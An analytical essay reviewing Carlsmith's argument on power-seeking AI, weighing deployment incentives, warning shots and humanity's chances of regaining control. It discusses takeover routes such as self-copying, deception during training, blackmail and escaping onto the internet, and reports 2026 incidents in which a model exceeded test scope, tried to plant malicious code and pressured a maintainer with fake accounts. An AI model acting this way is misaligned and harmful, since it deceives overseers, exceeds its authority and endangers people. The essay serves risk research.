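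Eli Lifland, another of the outside reviewers, pointed out that people might deploy systems that are not even superficially attractive, a case that Carlsmith's third premise leaves out. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to his total, partly to cover such cases, which include escapes from a laboratory. Whether this is enough depends mainly on how secure laboratories are, which his model of deliberate decisions doesn't address.

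Lifland also thought that the report's framing leads readers to underestimate the problem of many actors, because they tend to ask how likely a particular system is to disempower humanity when they should ask how likely the world is to reach a state in which nobody deploys such a system. As the calculation above shows, a forecaster who might estimate 5% for one fairly careful company should estimate much more for thirty of them. Carlsmith agreed that reaching a state in which nobody deploys such a system was important and that his report could have stressed it more.

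### Deployment in *AI as Normal Technology*

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the strongest opposing account of deployment in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people and institutions remained in control. They argue that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its deployment, so even rapid progress in the laboratory need not have sudden effects outside it.

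Their evidence for slow adoption is strongest where mistakes could do serious harm. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how fast companies could expand testing. Use has also been limited in ordinary office work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

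One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples supports Carlsmith's view as much as their own. The health-software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting a diagnosis that had already been made. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the case to explain why organisations are slow to adopt complex models, but hospitals adopted this one after tests that gave them false confidence.

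Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to give AI systems responsibility gradually. A robot that steals paperclips when told to fetch them as quickly as possible will be shut down and redesigned long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. They also describe many controls between trusting a system completely and having a person approve each action, which they think tends to become a formality. Operators can restrict a system to the access it needs, monitor it, audit it, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety limit. They predict that market forces will be the main reason humans stay in control, because a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be good business.

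Narayanan and Kapoor are in one respect more pessimistic than Carlsmith about competition. They describe races to the bottom on safety as extremely common in history, and list American garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mines and early aviation. These races ended when regulators made companies bear the cost of their accidents, and Carlsmith suggests the same explanation for drug safety. Their modern example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe the companies' safety records helped cause these outcomes.

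They also acknowledge a counterexample, in which social media companies competed to make their feeds more dependent on recommendation algorithms and neither the market nor regulators stopped them. People can usually tell whose car crashed, but it is very hard to trace a social harm to a particular algorithm. This suggests asking whether the harms in Carlsmith's scenario could be traced to their source. An AI agent that steals money and leaves a clear record resembles the car, while many agents that each gain a little improper influence resemble the social media feed. Carlsmith's worry includes both, and the market is much better at punishing the first kind of failure.

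The deepest disagreement is about deception. Narayanan and Kapoor call it "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and argue that defenders have advantages such as being able to inspect a system's internals. Their paperclip robot fails its early tests because it doesn't understand what people want, whereas Carlsmith's deceptive system passes because it understands this very well. Gradual promotion should work much as Narayanan and Kapoor describe if inspection can tell such a system from a safe one. Otherwise, a long record of good behaviour in minor roles is weak evidence about what the system will do in a major one.

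It is also unclear whether adoption will stay slow. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years, while medical systems that match human accuracy in research often need another three to five years before widespread use. Experts disagree about whether such delays will last, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews the arguments on each side. Regulation, liability and public resistance may delay adoption however capable AI becomes, but sufficiently advanced systems might adapt to each organisation and remove the obstacles to their own deployment. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* takes the second view, and also denies that control without alignment is enough to make advanced AI safe.

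Slow adoption would reduce the risk Carlsmith describes, but less than it may appear. That risk comes largely from the least cautious organisations, and the speed of diffusion reflects how quickly organisations in general adopt a technology. A technology can take thirty years to spread through the economy and still have a few reckless users in its second year. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that even an obscure deployer might lose control of a system that then copies itself, and they rely on well-defended infrastructure to limit the damage. Their analysis also excludes military AI, where the pressure to deploy may be greatest and outsiders can see least.

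I would still give their account considerable weight for ordinary commercial uses, where failures are visible and someone can sue.

### A model held back in 2026

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software.

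Anthropic chose not to sell a model that many customers would have paid for, which is direct evidence of restraint. The case is only a partial test of Carlsmith's argument, because the stated concern was about people misusing the model's hacking skills, while his argument is about systems that seek power for themselves. Hidden objectives are harder to measure than dangerous skills, so a decision to withhold a system because of its objectives would rest on weaker evidence.

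A model can be deployed even if access to it is restricted. By Carlsmith's definition, Mythos Preview was deployed as soon as the selected organisations began using it to secure their software. Anthropic limited who could use the model but did not keep it in the laboratory, which fits Carlsmith's claim that useful systems are hard to leave there. Even a company that kept a model to itself might use it to write software or direct research. Once people acted on the model's output, it would have the indirect influence that Carlsmith counts as deployment.

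Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that holding models back can achieve much on its own. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who supports exceptional government measures, including limits on what companies may release. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones, partly because of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Limits on release can therefore delay public access to similar capabilities by only a few months. They call Project Glasswing "important but insufficient" and would rather put the effort into defending hospitals, schools and power grids.

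Their argument is about misuse, but it also applies to misalignment. If others can match a leading model within months, the number of actors who must show restraint grows just as quickly, and each company gains less by waiting. An executive who expects a rival to release a similar model by the autumn may conclude that holding back will cost the company money without making anyone safer.

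## Whether warnings will prevent a major failure

Even if companies release unsafe AI systems, the harm might stay small. Early systems will probably misbehave in ways that people notice, and people can then repair them, restrict them or stop using them. Carlsmith's fourth premise is that misaligned systems will do damage on the scale of $1 trillion despite these corrections. He gives it a probability of 65%.

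That number is conditional on the first three premises being true. If they are, somebody will probably be tempted to release an unsafe system, and most of the remaining uncertainty is about how people will respond to the first signs of trouble.

### The trillion-dollar threshold

Carlsmith gives $1 trillion as an example of high impact, not as an exact threshold. He compares it to six Hurricane Katrinas, at about $160 billion each. It is also about 1.3 times his $770 billion figure for the Chernobyl nuclear accident, and one-sixteenth of the $16 trillion that the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated Covid-19 would cost the United States.

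The trillion dollars is a total for all the misaligned systems in use. One disaster could reach that total, but so could ten thousand thefts and acts of sabotage that cost $100 million each. Spread over thirty years, the total comes to about $33 billion a year, and losses of that size might never cause general alarm.

Carlsmith doubts the premise partly because a trillion-dollar failure would be a huge mistake, which companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid. These reasons are strongest if one company can foresee causing the whole disaster. A company whose product causes one ten-thousandth of the damage, mostly to other people, has much less reason to be careful.

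Carlsmith gives two other reasons for his 35% probability that the premise is false. First, the misaligned systems may be too limited to do so much harm. For example, a system whose only goal is to finish today's task has little use for power that would take months to gain. Second, he expects "a good number of warning shots" before any failure this large, so the premise can be true only if people haven't responded adequately. He doesn't say how much of the 35% comes from each reason.

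### What counts as a warning shot

Carlsmith uses "warning shot" to mean an incident in which a fairly weak system seeks power in a misaligned way and people notice and correct it. He expects most warning shots to come from weak systems because these are easier to stop and worse at predicting when someone will catch them. A system might lie to its operators, break out of a test environment, access computers without permission, or tamper with its reward signal. Ordinary errors don't count, so Carlsmith excludes the false information produced by GPT-3.

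He would rather have such warnings early, when the systems are easier to control and researchers have more time to work out what went wrong. Researchers could try to provoke the behaviour in sealed environments, and he thinks they may well put a lot of effort into this.

In 2020, Ben Garfinkel gave an optimistic version of the argument, which Carlsmith quotes. He argued that if AI progress is gradual and misalignment is a real problem, people should see signs of it well before it becomes catastrophic. He hoped they would then not "plough ahead creating systems that keep failing in this horrible, confusing way". He also pointed out to Carlsmith that some responses, such as recalling a product, can be quick.

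### Why warnings might not be enough

Carlsmith thinks it is overoptimistic to rely on warnings to prevent a major failure. People may recognise a problem without being able to solve it, and some apparent solutions only hide it. If developers penalise a system whenever they catch it lying, it may learn to avoid the lies they can detect, and the training may even help it learn which lies those are. The developers would then see fewer lies without having made the system honest.

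Carlsmith also expects visible warnings to become rarer as systems become more capable, whether or not alignment has improved. A more capable system can better predict which behaviour people are looking for and which attempts to gain power would fail. Suppose developers think a new training method is equally likely to have fixed a system's objectives or only taught it to be careful. If either change would make the bad behaviour disappear from their tests, its disappearance leaves the odds even. Carlsmith worries that developers will instead conclude that they have solved the problem, or that earlier systems misbehaved only because they weren't intelligent enough.

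AI systems might never go through a period of open misbehaviour. A system that understands why power is useful may need only slightly more understanding to see why it shouldn't get caught. If so, there could be few warnings even if AI capabilities in general advance slowly.

Warnings may not stop the least cautious developers. Carlsmith finds it plausible that all reasonably cautious actors will one day know that certain systems are prone to seek power, and that others will use those systems anyway. Better research on detecting misalignment wouldn't solve this. A safe method with almost no drawbacks would help more, since even careless developers might adopt it. If the safe method is expensive or makes systems less useful, a drawback that AI researchers call an alignment tax, the cautious developers will need some way to make the others use it too.

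All of these difficulties are worse if AI advances quickly. Suppose that, at today's pace, systems would spend two years capable enough to give a serious warning but still weak enough to stop. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, that period would last about ten weeks. A company can withdraw a product in that time, but legislation is slower. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it did not enter into force until August 2024.

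### The climate comparison

Climate change is Carlsmith's main example of a warning that people didn't act on adequately. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. The highest levels of government began paying attention to the issue in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. When Carlsmith wrote in 2021, the problem was still getting worse.

Carlsmith mentions several differences that make AI look more manageable. An AI failure could cause harm sooner and more directly, and people might more easily identify who caused it. The anonymous software engineer's objection about the number of actors also suggests that AI is more manageable.

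The engineer is right that a small number of developers could negotiate an agreement more easily, and that governments could more easily check their compliance. But an agreement on AI may need to be more complete than one on climate. Eliminating 95% of carbon emissions would prevent most future warming, but if 95% of AI developers stopped building dangerous systems, one of the remaining 5% could still cause a major failure, and it would have fewer competitors.

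The objection also counts only those who can build an APS system. Many more people could use one if its developer sold access or let others download it. A customer who connects the system to a bank or a factory may then give it the opportunity to seek power. So the number of people whose decisions matter could be much closer to the number of carbon emitters than the engineer suggests, especially if developers don't control what their customers do.

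Climate change shows that people can understand a danger for decades without dealing with it. But most of its harm has built up gradually, so it is a poor guide to how people would respond to a sudden accident.

### Nuclear power and other cases of restraint

Nuclear power is a better comparison for accidents, and a more encouraging one, since accidents helped to reduce its use. Carlsmith adds that this reduction may have done more harm than good. Even if it did, the example still supports the idea that warnings work, because a response doesn't have to be wise to prevent a disaster. A frightened public that demands a ban on all advanced AI agents might give up many benefits but still avoid the trillion-dollar failure.

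Carlsmith makes a similar point in his replies to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, which are included in Soares's review, *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). He suggests that some kinds of incompetence would be helpful. People tend to be suspicious of new and ethically strange technologies, and they have reacted strongly to small incidents such as accidents with self-driving cars.

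He mentions Chernobyl and Three Mile Island as instructive examples of how societies react to disasters much smaller than a pandemic. Chernobyl is the weaker support for the optimistic case because it cost $770 billion, according to Carlsmith's report, which is more than three-quarters of the amount that defines a high-impact failure. An AI accident that expensive would almost be the failure that the warning was supposed to prevent. Three Mile Island, a partial meltdown in Pennsylvania in 1979, is the better precedent because it released little radiation and still turned many Americans against nuclear power.

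Carlsmith's other examples are weaker evidence about warnings. People avoided human cloning without needing an accident first, and companies and armies gave up little by abstaining. The fourth premise assumes strong incentives to build APS systems, so a case with weak incentives has little bearing on it. The limited spread of nuclear weapons is more relevant because governments had powerful reasons to want them. But nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities that inspectors can look for, while anyone with a copy of an AI model can run it given enough ordinary commercial hardware.

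### Covid-19 and gain-of-function research

Soares expects people to waste the warnings they get. His example is Covid-19, which he calls a $10 trillion warning shot about pandemics. He bets that governments still won't end gain-of-function research worldwide (experiments that make pathogens more dangerous or better at spreading) or build the capacity to develop and distribute vaccines quickly.

He then argues that AI would be harder to restrain than gain-of-function research, because AI has large, obvious benefits and enormous business interests behind it, while gain-of-function research has doubtful benefits and only a handful of academics to defend it. If governments can't stop gain-of-function research, he sees no reason to expect them to make AI development safe. Carlsmith replied that he found this example "fairly compelling".

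The COVID-19 pandemic is a strong example of failure to prepare, but a less clear test of whether people act against the cause of a disaster. Scientists and governments still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory, so supporters of gain-of-function research could deny that the pandemic was a warning about their work. The comparison fits AI best if the cause of an AI failure is similarly uncertain. If investigators had a record of an AI system planning and carrying out an attack, the system's developer would find it much harder to avoid blame.

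Carlsmith answered with his own scenario, in which a rogue AI crashes the financial system and tries to kill everyone with a biological weapon. It kills 50 million people before others stop it by shutting down the internet and destroying many computers. He thought this could lead to research bans and intense international coordination, and that some countries might threaten to bomb others that built very large computing clusters. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough to change people's minds.

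Their agreement doesn't settle much about the fourth premise, because an event that killed 50 million people would itself be a high-impact failure. It is relevant to whether people could regain control afterwards. To prevent the failure, people would have to respond to something much smaller.

Soares also doubts that events like the one in Carlsmith's scenario are likely. He thinks there is only a narrow range of capability in which a system can do a trillion dollars of damage but cannot kill everybody. His rough analogy is that a million hours of work by six-year-olds might be useless for some project, while a million hours by fourteen-year-olds would not be. If AI systems improve in the same uneven way, developers could go quickly from harmless systems to unstoppable ones. Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he had been considering revising his probability for disempowerment to reflect this.

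A narrow band would still allow smaller warnings, such as a system that steals money or escapes from a test. Soares expects people to dismiss these by saying the system made its mistake because it was too stupid. He therefore thinks the large warnings probably won't come and the small ones won't be enough.

### Estimates of a high-impact failure

Neel Nanda suggested that Carlsmith treat warning shots as a separate variable, which makes it easier to see where the reviewers disagree. Let *w* be the probability that a clear warning comes in time, and *r* the probability that people respond to it well enough to prevent a major failure. If nothing else could prevent the failure, then

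P(high-impact failure) = 1 − *w* × *r*.

If warnings were the only thing that could prevent a major failure, Carlsmith's 65% would make *w* × *r* equal to 0.35, as with a 70% chance of a timely warning and a 50% chance of an adequate response. The figure for warnings alone would have to be lower, because some of his doubt comes from the systems' limits and from people's other reasons to be careful.

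The anonymous software engineer gave the premise 10% because they were optimistic that warnings and feedback would prevent such failures. For this simple model to give 10%, both *w* and *r* would have to be at least 90%. The engineer was not optimistic about the rest of the argument, and gave 80% to alignment being difficult and 90% to disempowerment if a high-impact failure did occur. The engineer's overall estimate was about 2%. With Carlsmith's 65% for this premise and no other changes, it would have been about 15%, three times Carlsmith's total.

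Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, gave 90%. He observed that much of other people's optimism depends on warning shots, but he saw many ways suitable ones might never arrive. He also doubted that society would respond adequately. A 25% chance of a timely warning and a 40% chance of a good response would produce his number, as would many other combinations. Soares gave 95% when he chose quick figures for all six premises. Even frequent warnings would make little difference to his estimate, because he expects people to waste them.

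Someone can give this premise a high probability and still think a dangerous situation is unlikely to arise, because the premise only concerns what happens if one does. David Wallace also gave 95%, but his total was 2% because he thought developers were unlikely to build APS systems by 2070 or to find them hard to align. Christian Tarsney was somewhat more optimistic about avoiding major failures and gave 40%.

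The anonymous computer scientist gave more than 80%, but pointed out that warnings might come from human misuse of AI as well as from misaligned systems. A serious crime committed with an AI agent could lead governments to regulate all such agents, which would raise the chance of a useful response. How much this helps depends on the rules, since monitoring what agents do could catch a misaligned system but checking customers' identities would not.

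The superforecasters' final median for the premise was 25%, compared with Carlsmith's 65%, but they gave the three premises before it higher probabilities than he did. Multiplying their medians for the first four premises gives about a 10% chance that all four are true, compared with Carlsmith's 13.5%. A product of medians is only a rough guide to what the group believed, but it suggests that they thought a trillion-dollar failure was nearly as likely as Carlsmith did, and that their totals differ mostly because of what they expected to happen afterwards.

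Individual forecasts varied widely before the group discussed them. Two superforecasters were certain that, given the earlier premises, safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones. One of them, who had expertise in AI, gave a high-impact failure a probability of 0.001%, while the other, who had no such expertise, gave it 100%. Their disagreement must therefore be about what people would do next or how much harm the unsafe systems could cause.

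### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that in 9 of the 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

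The model used deception and tried to get around other people's controls, both kinds of behaviour Carlsmith had in mind. It is less clear that the model was seeking power, since it was working on the task the testers had set. It often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. If that was an honest mistake, the failure was partly one of skill rather than objectives.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by running the model in simulated copies of the original test. The model again often concluded that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. This makes an honest mistake a less convincing explanation. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models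 from other companies showed similar results. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. Carlsmith and Soares both fear that people will explain warnings away, and evaluators who follow this advice will be less likely to do so.

People also have to find a warning before they can respond to it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth happened in January, but it was in a set of transcripts that the search missed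 and that the company didn't come across until August. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

These incidents are good evidence that misaligned behaviour can become visible while systems are still weak enough for people to stop them, so they should make a forecaster more confident that some warnings will come. But one of the incidents took seven months to find. A delay that long would be dangerous if AI systems were improving much faster, and a more capable system might have left less evidence.

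The responses were fairly quick. UK AISI published an incident report on 4 August. It has since improved the security and monitoring of its tests and no longer leaves internet access on by default. Anthropic notified everyone affected by the four incidents it had found. These steps should prevent similar accidents, but they mostly change testing conditions. UK AISI distinguishes this work from its investigation of why the model misbehaved, and says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

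Harmless incidents can also make people less careful. NASA engineers saw damage to the seals on the space shuttle's booster rockets after several safe flights and came to accept it as normal, which safety researchers call the normalisation of deviance. In 1986, a seal failure destroyed the shuttle *Challenger*. AI developers could make the same mistake if they treat each harmless incident as proof that their precautions are working.

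Investigations and published reports show that people are paying attention, but a developer that disagrees with them doesn't have to act on them. Addressing Carlsmith's concern about developers who press on regardless would require rules that even the least cautious have to follow. UK AISI's access to models illustrates the difference between attention and binding rules. In September 2026, about a month after the institute published its incident report, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the British testers.

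The decision shows that a developer could decline the institute's scrutiny soon after that scrutiny exposed a serious problem. It doesn't prove that Anthropic tested the new model less thoroughly, since a company can run its own tests or use other evaluators. For the anonymous engineer's 10% to be realistic, warnings would have to lead to safeguards that developers can't opt out of, or to safe methods that burden them so little that they have no reason to opt out.

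## Whether people can regain control after a major failure

Even if the warnings weren't enough and misaligned AI systems did a trillion dollars of damage, people might still recover. A trillion dollars is about 1% of what the world economy produces in a year, and countries have come through wars and pandemics that cost far more. Carlsmith's fifth premise is that the AI systems keep expanding their power until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost its own. Carlsmith gives this a 40% probability, assuming that the first four premises are true.

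In explaining the number, he says that six Hurricane Katrinas are very different from the end of human control, and he thinks the damage may well stop short of the latter, especially if AI improves slowly. But he also thinks a world with failures on this scale is in serious trouble. By assumption, safe systems are hard to build, people have strong reasons to build unsafe ones, and nobody has managed to prevent a disaster. The same problems will make the next disaster harder to prevent.

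Because of the word "permanently", the premise would be false if AI systems ruled the world for ten years and people then overthrew them. The word also makes the premise hard to check, since an observer in 2070 could see that people had lost power but not whether they would ever get it back.

### How people could stop a misaligned system

If a laboratory notices that its system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet, it can easily shut the system down. It would be much harder to remove a system that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world.

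Even a very capable system may seek power and fail to get it. Carlsmith discusses what such a system would need, most of which is difficult to obtain in secret. Scientific research often requires laboratories, workers and slow physical experiments. A factory for advanced computer chips costs billions of dollars. A system skilled at hacking would still have to beat the defences of its time, which may be much better than those of 2021. And a system that outperforms every individual human worker may not outperform the best human organisations, especially if they have their own AI tools.

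The AI system would have advantages too. Its copies might coordinate better than any human group. It could pay people to work for it, deceive them or blackmail them, and if factories and weapons were already automated, it might need few people at all. Nuclear deterrence depends on knowing where to strike back, and software may have no such location. People would still have the advantage that they built the world's infrastructure for their own use.

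A serious failure would also change how people behave. Companies might recall products, governments might pass laws and sign agreements, and a frightening enough incident might lead to worldwide bans that nobody would consider today. Carlsmith calls these corrective feedback loops, because each response affects how developers build and use the next systems. He thinks they could well be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

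A recall works only while the maker still controls the product. A ban can stop developers from building more dangerous systems, but it does nothing about copies that have already escaped. People would have to find those copies and shut them out of other computers, and defensive AI would matter most for that task.

### Why the response might not be enough

Rapid progress would leave people less time to respond and would also make a small lead more valuable. If AI capability, on some suitable measure, doubles every year, a developer six months ahead has systems about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes them 64 times as capable. The leader could itself be a misaligned system. Carlsmith doesn't assume that progress will be this fast, or that one system or company will pull ahead of the others, but he thinks either would make correction harder.

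Safety methods that make AI systems less capable are a problem even if progress is slow. Suppose the only reliable way to align a system makes it half as capable. People who defend themselves with aligned systems then need twice the resources to match an attacker that uses unsafe ones. They are at a disadvantage in trying to regain control unless they have far more computers, money or allies.

Some failures may also stay hidden after deployment. A misaligned system with long-term aims could behave well for years because an open attempt to take power would probably fail. If other systems then caused enough disorder, the attempt might become worth the risk. One visible failure could therefore set off others just when people were least able to deal with them.

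People might also decide that correction would do too much damage. If a system had made enough backup copies, removing them all could mean shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. Carlsmith imagines that people might then agree to share power with it, or try to confine it to some limited domain. The premise would not yet be true, because humanity would still have some power. He doubts that such an arrangement would be stable, because a system with long-term goals would still have reasons to seek more power and would keep getting chances to take it.

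He concludes that an adequate response will probably have to address at least one of the original causes: the difficulty of alignment, the incentives to use unsafe systems, or the number of people able to use them. Shutting down one rogue system doesn't change any of these.

### Aschenbrenner's argument from rivalry

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, reviewed Carlsmith's draft in the summer of 2021. On the Open Philanthropy form, he accepted Carlsmith's probabilities for incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures, but put disempowerment at 20%. He thought correction would be much easier than Carlsmith did, mainly because powerful agents keep one another in check.

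Aschenbrenner sees human society as a collection of "depraved agents" restrained by competition. He describes China, for example, as a misaligned and probably power-seeking agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. He also cites Amazon, a powerful company whose aims differ from society's but which society more or less manages to direct. He expects a rogue AI to face the same kind of opposition because other advanced AI systems would already exist. Many would specialise in cyber defence, and the American and Chinese militaries would have built theirs to fight each other.

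Carlsmith replied that rival AI systems can restrain each other without leaving humans any power. Chimpanzees, for example, have gained nothing from the fact that no single human rules the world. He imagined a world of very powerful systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website and strong enough to hold off the others. Humans couldn't compete with any of them. Aschenbrenner therefore has to show that people, with the tools they control, would remain serious competitors.

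According to Carlsmith, people could regain control in two ways. They might learn to build aligned APS systems as capable as the misaligned ones. Or they might fail to do that but keep up through other advantages, such as simpler AI tools, good cybersecurity, existing armies and control of computing power. He thinks these other advantages are mostly a temporary fix, because the misaligned systems will keep improving. He suspected that his main disagreement with Aschenbrenner was about how much these advantages are worth.

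Aschenbrenner's examples, China and Amazon, also have a weakness that the exchange doesn't mention: both consist of people. A government that wants to conquer the world needs soldiers and engineers, who can refuse to help and who would suffer if the plan went wrong. Carlsmith notes in his report that human abilities and values constrain corporations in ways that wouldn't apply to a fully non-human one. Competition between states and firms has therefore been safer for humanity than competition between machines might be.

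Carlsmith concedes that the chimpanzee comparison has a weakness. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of how AI systems develop and what powers they receive. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people will become weak, only that rivalry among the strong doesn't necessarily protect the weak.

### Whether the systems would all fail together

Aschenbrenner found it implausible that many different AI systems would fail in the same way. He thought people would lose control only if the systems collaborated in deceiving everyone from the beginning, and that there would be many chances for one of them to slip up or defect.

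Carlsmith answered on the Open Philanthropy form that systems can all be misaligned without all being deceptive, and can all be deceptive without working together. He expects misalignment to be correlated because, if nobody has worked out how to align an APS system, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. Similarly, if no carmaker knew how to make brakes that work in the rain, cars of every make would crash in wet weather without any coordination.

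But Aschenbrenner has a point that the absence of a conspiracy still matters, because misaligned systems that aren't working together might expose one another or make deals with humans. Carlsmith agreed that people should try to encourage such defections. If AI advances slowly and many systems have similar power, he expects complicated bargaining between humans and AIs that are not yet overwhelmingly strong, which he called "a source of comfort". He didn't say how much of his 60% chance of avoiding disempowerment comes from this.

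Aschenbrenner also expected it to be fairly easy to tell one AI system to fight another. Carlsmith doubted this, because a misaligned system will by definition seize power in some of the situations it meets, so making it fight reliably for its owner is close to the alignment problem that people have failed to solve. An owner who wants the system to win will also be tempted to give it more resources and more freedom to act.

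Aschenbrenner accepted that long-lasting deception would defeat his argument. If AI systems seemed harmless for ten years while people gradually gave them control of everything, including the military, it would be too late to stop them. He thought this unlikely because the systems would have to pass extensive tests and win the trust of rival governments. Carlsmith imagined a messier scenario, in which AI systems take much of their power without anyone giving it to them. One might escape onto the internet and quietly make money, while another might persuade a company to do what it wants. People might never deal with these cases, and would live with them as they do with the world's other problems.

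Aschenbrenner was confident partly because he expected highly capable AI without strategic awareness to arrive well before APS systems, giving defenders years of experience and good tools. The agents that companies now sell may not be APS systems, but they run on the same language models that answer questions and write code, which suggests that the gap could be shorter than he expected.

### Cutting off computing power

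Aschenbrenner's most concrete proposal was to attack the hardware. AI systems need many chips, which are physical objects that governments can find. If a misaligned system began taking over, the US Navy could intercept shipments of new chips, and missiles could destroy the system's data centres. He thought a system would need most, or at least a large share, of the world's computing power to take control, and he saw no reason why people would let it get that much.

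Carlsmith agreed that monitoring the largest concentrations of computing power would help, but replied that training a system takes far more computing power than running one. An existing system could do great harm with a small share of the world's computers, for example by helping to make a biological weapon. It could also buy or steal more computing power, persuade people to provide it, or improve its own software to need less.

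Governments would also have to agree to use the weapon. They might not be sure that a particular data centre was running a dangerous system, and it might belong to one of their own agencies or to a nuclear-armed rival. If dozens of projects were dangerous, governments might be unable to stop them all.

Controlling chips therefore looks more useful for slowing a threat than for ending it. Without new hardware, a rogue system would find it harder to run millions of copies of itself or train a more capable successor, which would give people time. But neither Aschenbrenner nor Carlsmith estimates how much computing power a takeover would require. If a takeover requires half the world's supply, Aschenbrenner is probably right that people could prevent it, but if one ordinary data centre is enough, his plan would often fail.

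### A moratorium after a frightening incident

Aschenbrenner also imagined a particularly scary incident in which people shut down the rogue system. Governments would then impose a moratorium on such systems while researchers used safer, narrower AI to work on alignment. He thought modern societies were, if anything, too cautious about new technology. Regulators paused the Johnson & Johnson Covid-19 vaccine over extremely rare side effects while a dangerous variant was spreading. In 2020, no country ran human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, although he thought these could have brought vaccines into use at least six months earlier and given a country that ran them a huge advantage.

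The vaccine examples are good evidence that competition doesn't always overcome caution, but they are less helpful for judging whether caution would work after an AI disaster. Regulators already had legal authority over vaccines, each country could act without the others' agreement, and a pause took effect as soon as clinics stopped giving the injections. A moratorium on AI would need new agreements, and a regulator's order to developers would not stop systems that had already escaped.

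Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's 65% for a high-impact failure, so he didn't expect caution to prevent the first trillion dollars of damage. He thought people might tolerate harm on the scale of climate change but would act together against an attempt to take over the world, as the Allies did against Nazi Germany. This distinction makes his position consistent, but it also means that his 20% estimate depends on people recognising an attempted takeover. The war he cites also killed tens of millions of people before the Allies won.

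Carlsmith thought a global moratorium on a profitable and militarily important industry was a lot to ask. He added on the Open Philanthropy form that there might be only a narrow range in which a system could frighten the whole world into acting but not succeed. Soares made a similar argument about large warnings.

This reply is hard to reconcile with his own 40% estimate. The fifth premise applies only after misaligned systems have done about a trillion dollars of damage, and he gives a 60% chance that people keep control from there. So in most of the cases he is considering, the systems can do enormous harm but do not take over. He could answer that the damage might be spread over thousands of smaller incidents, none frightening enough to produce a moratorium. That would explain the 60%, but without a moratorium, people would need some other way to stay in control.

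The other safeguards, which Carlsmith describes as temporary, may be enough if they last until researchers solve alignment. If people relying on them had a 3% chance of permanently losing control each year, the risk would be 14% over five years and 60% over thirty. Carlsmith's case for 40% therefore depends on how long people would have to rely on these safeguards, which he does not estimate.

### Capability and organisation

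A simple model can separate the two judgements that the 40% combines, about how capable the AI systems are and how well people will organise against them. Let *s* be the probability that the systems are so strong that even a well-organised response would fail, *m* the probability that only a well-organised response would succeed, and *r* the probability that people manage one in that case. In all the remaining cases the systems are too weak, or want too little, to take control even from a disorganised world. Then

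P(disempowerment) = *s* + *m* × (1 − *r*).

A forecaster who thinks mostly about capability might set *s* at 35%, *m* at 10% and *r* at 50%, which gives a risk of 40%. Another, who thinks mostly about politics, might set *s* at 5%, *m* at 70% and *r* at 50%, and also get 40%. If governments prepared so well that *r* rose to 90%, the first forecaster's estimate would fall only to 36%, while the second's would fall to 12%. The two should therefore disagree about how much the preparation would help, even though their original estimates were the same.

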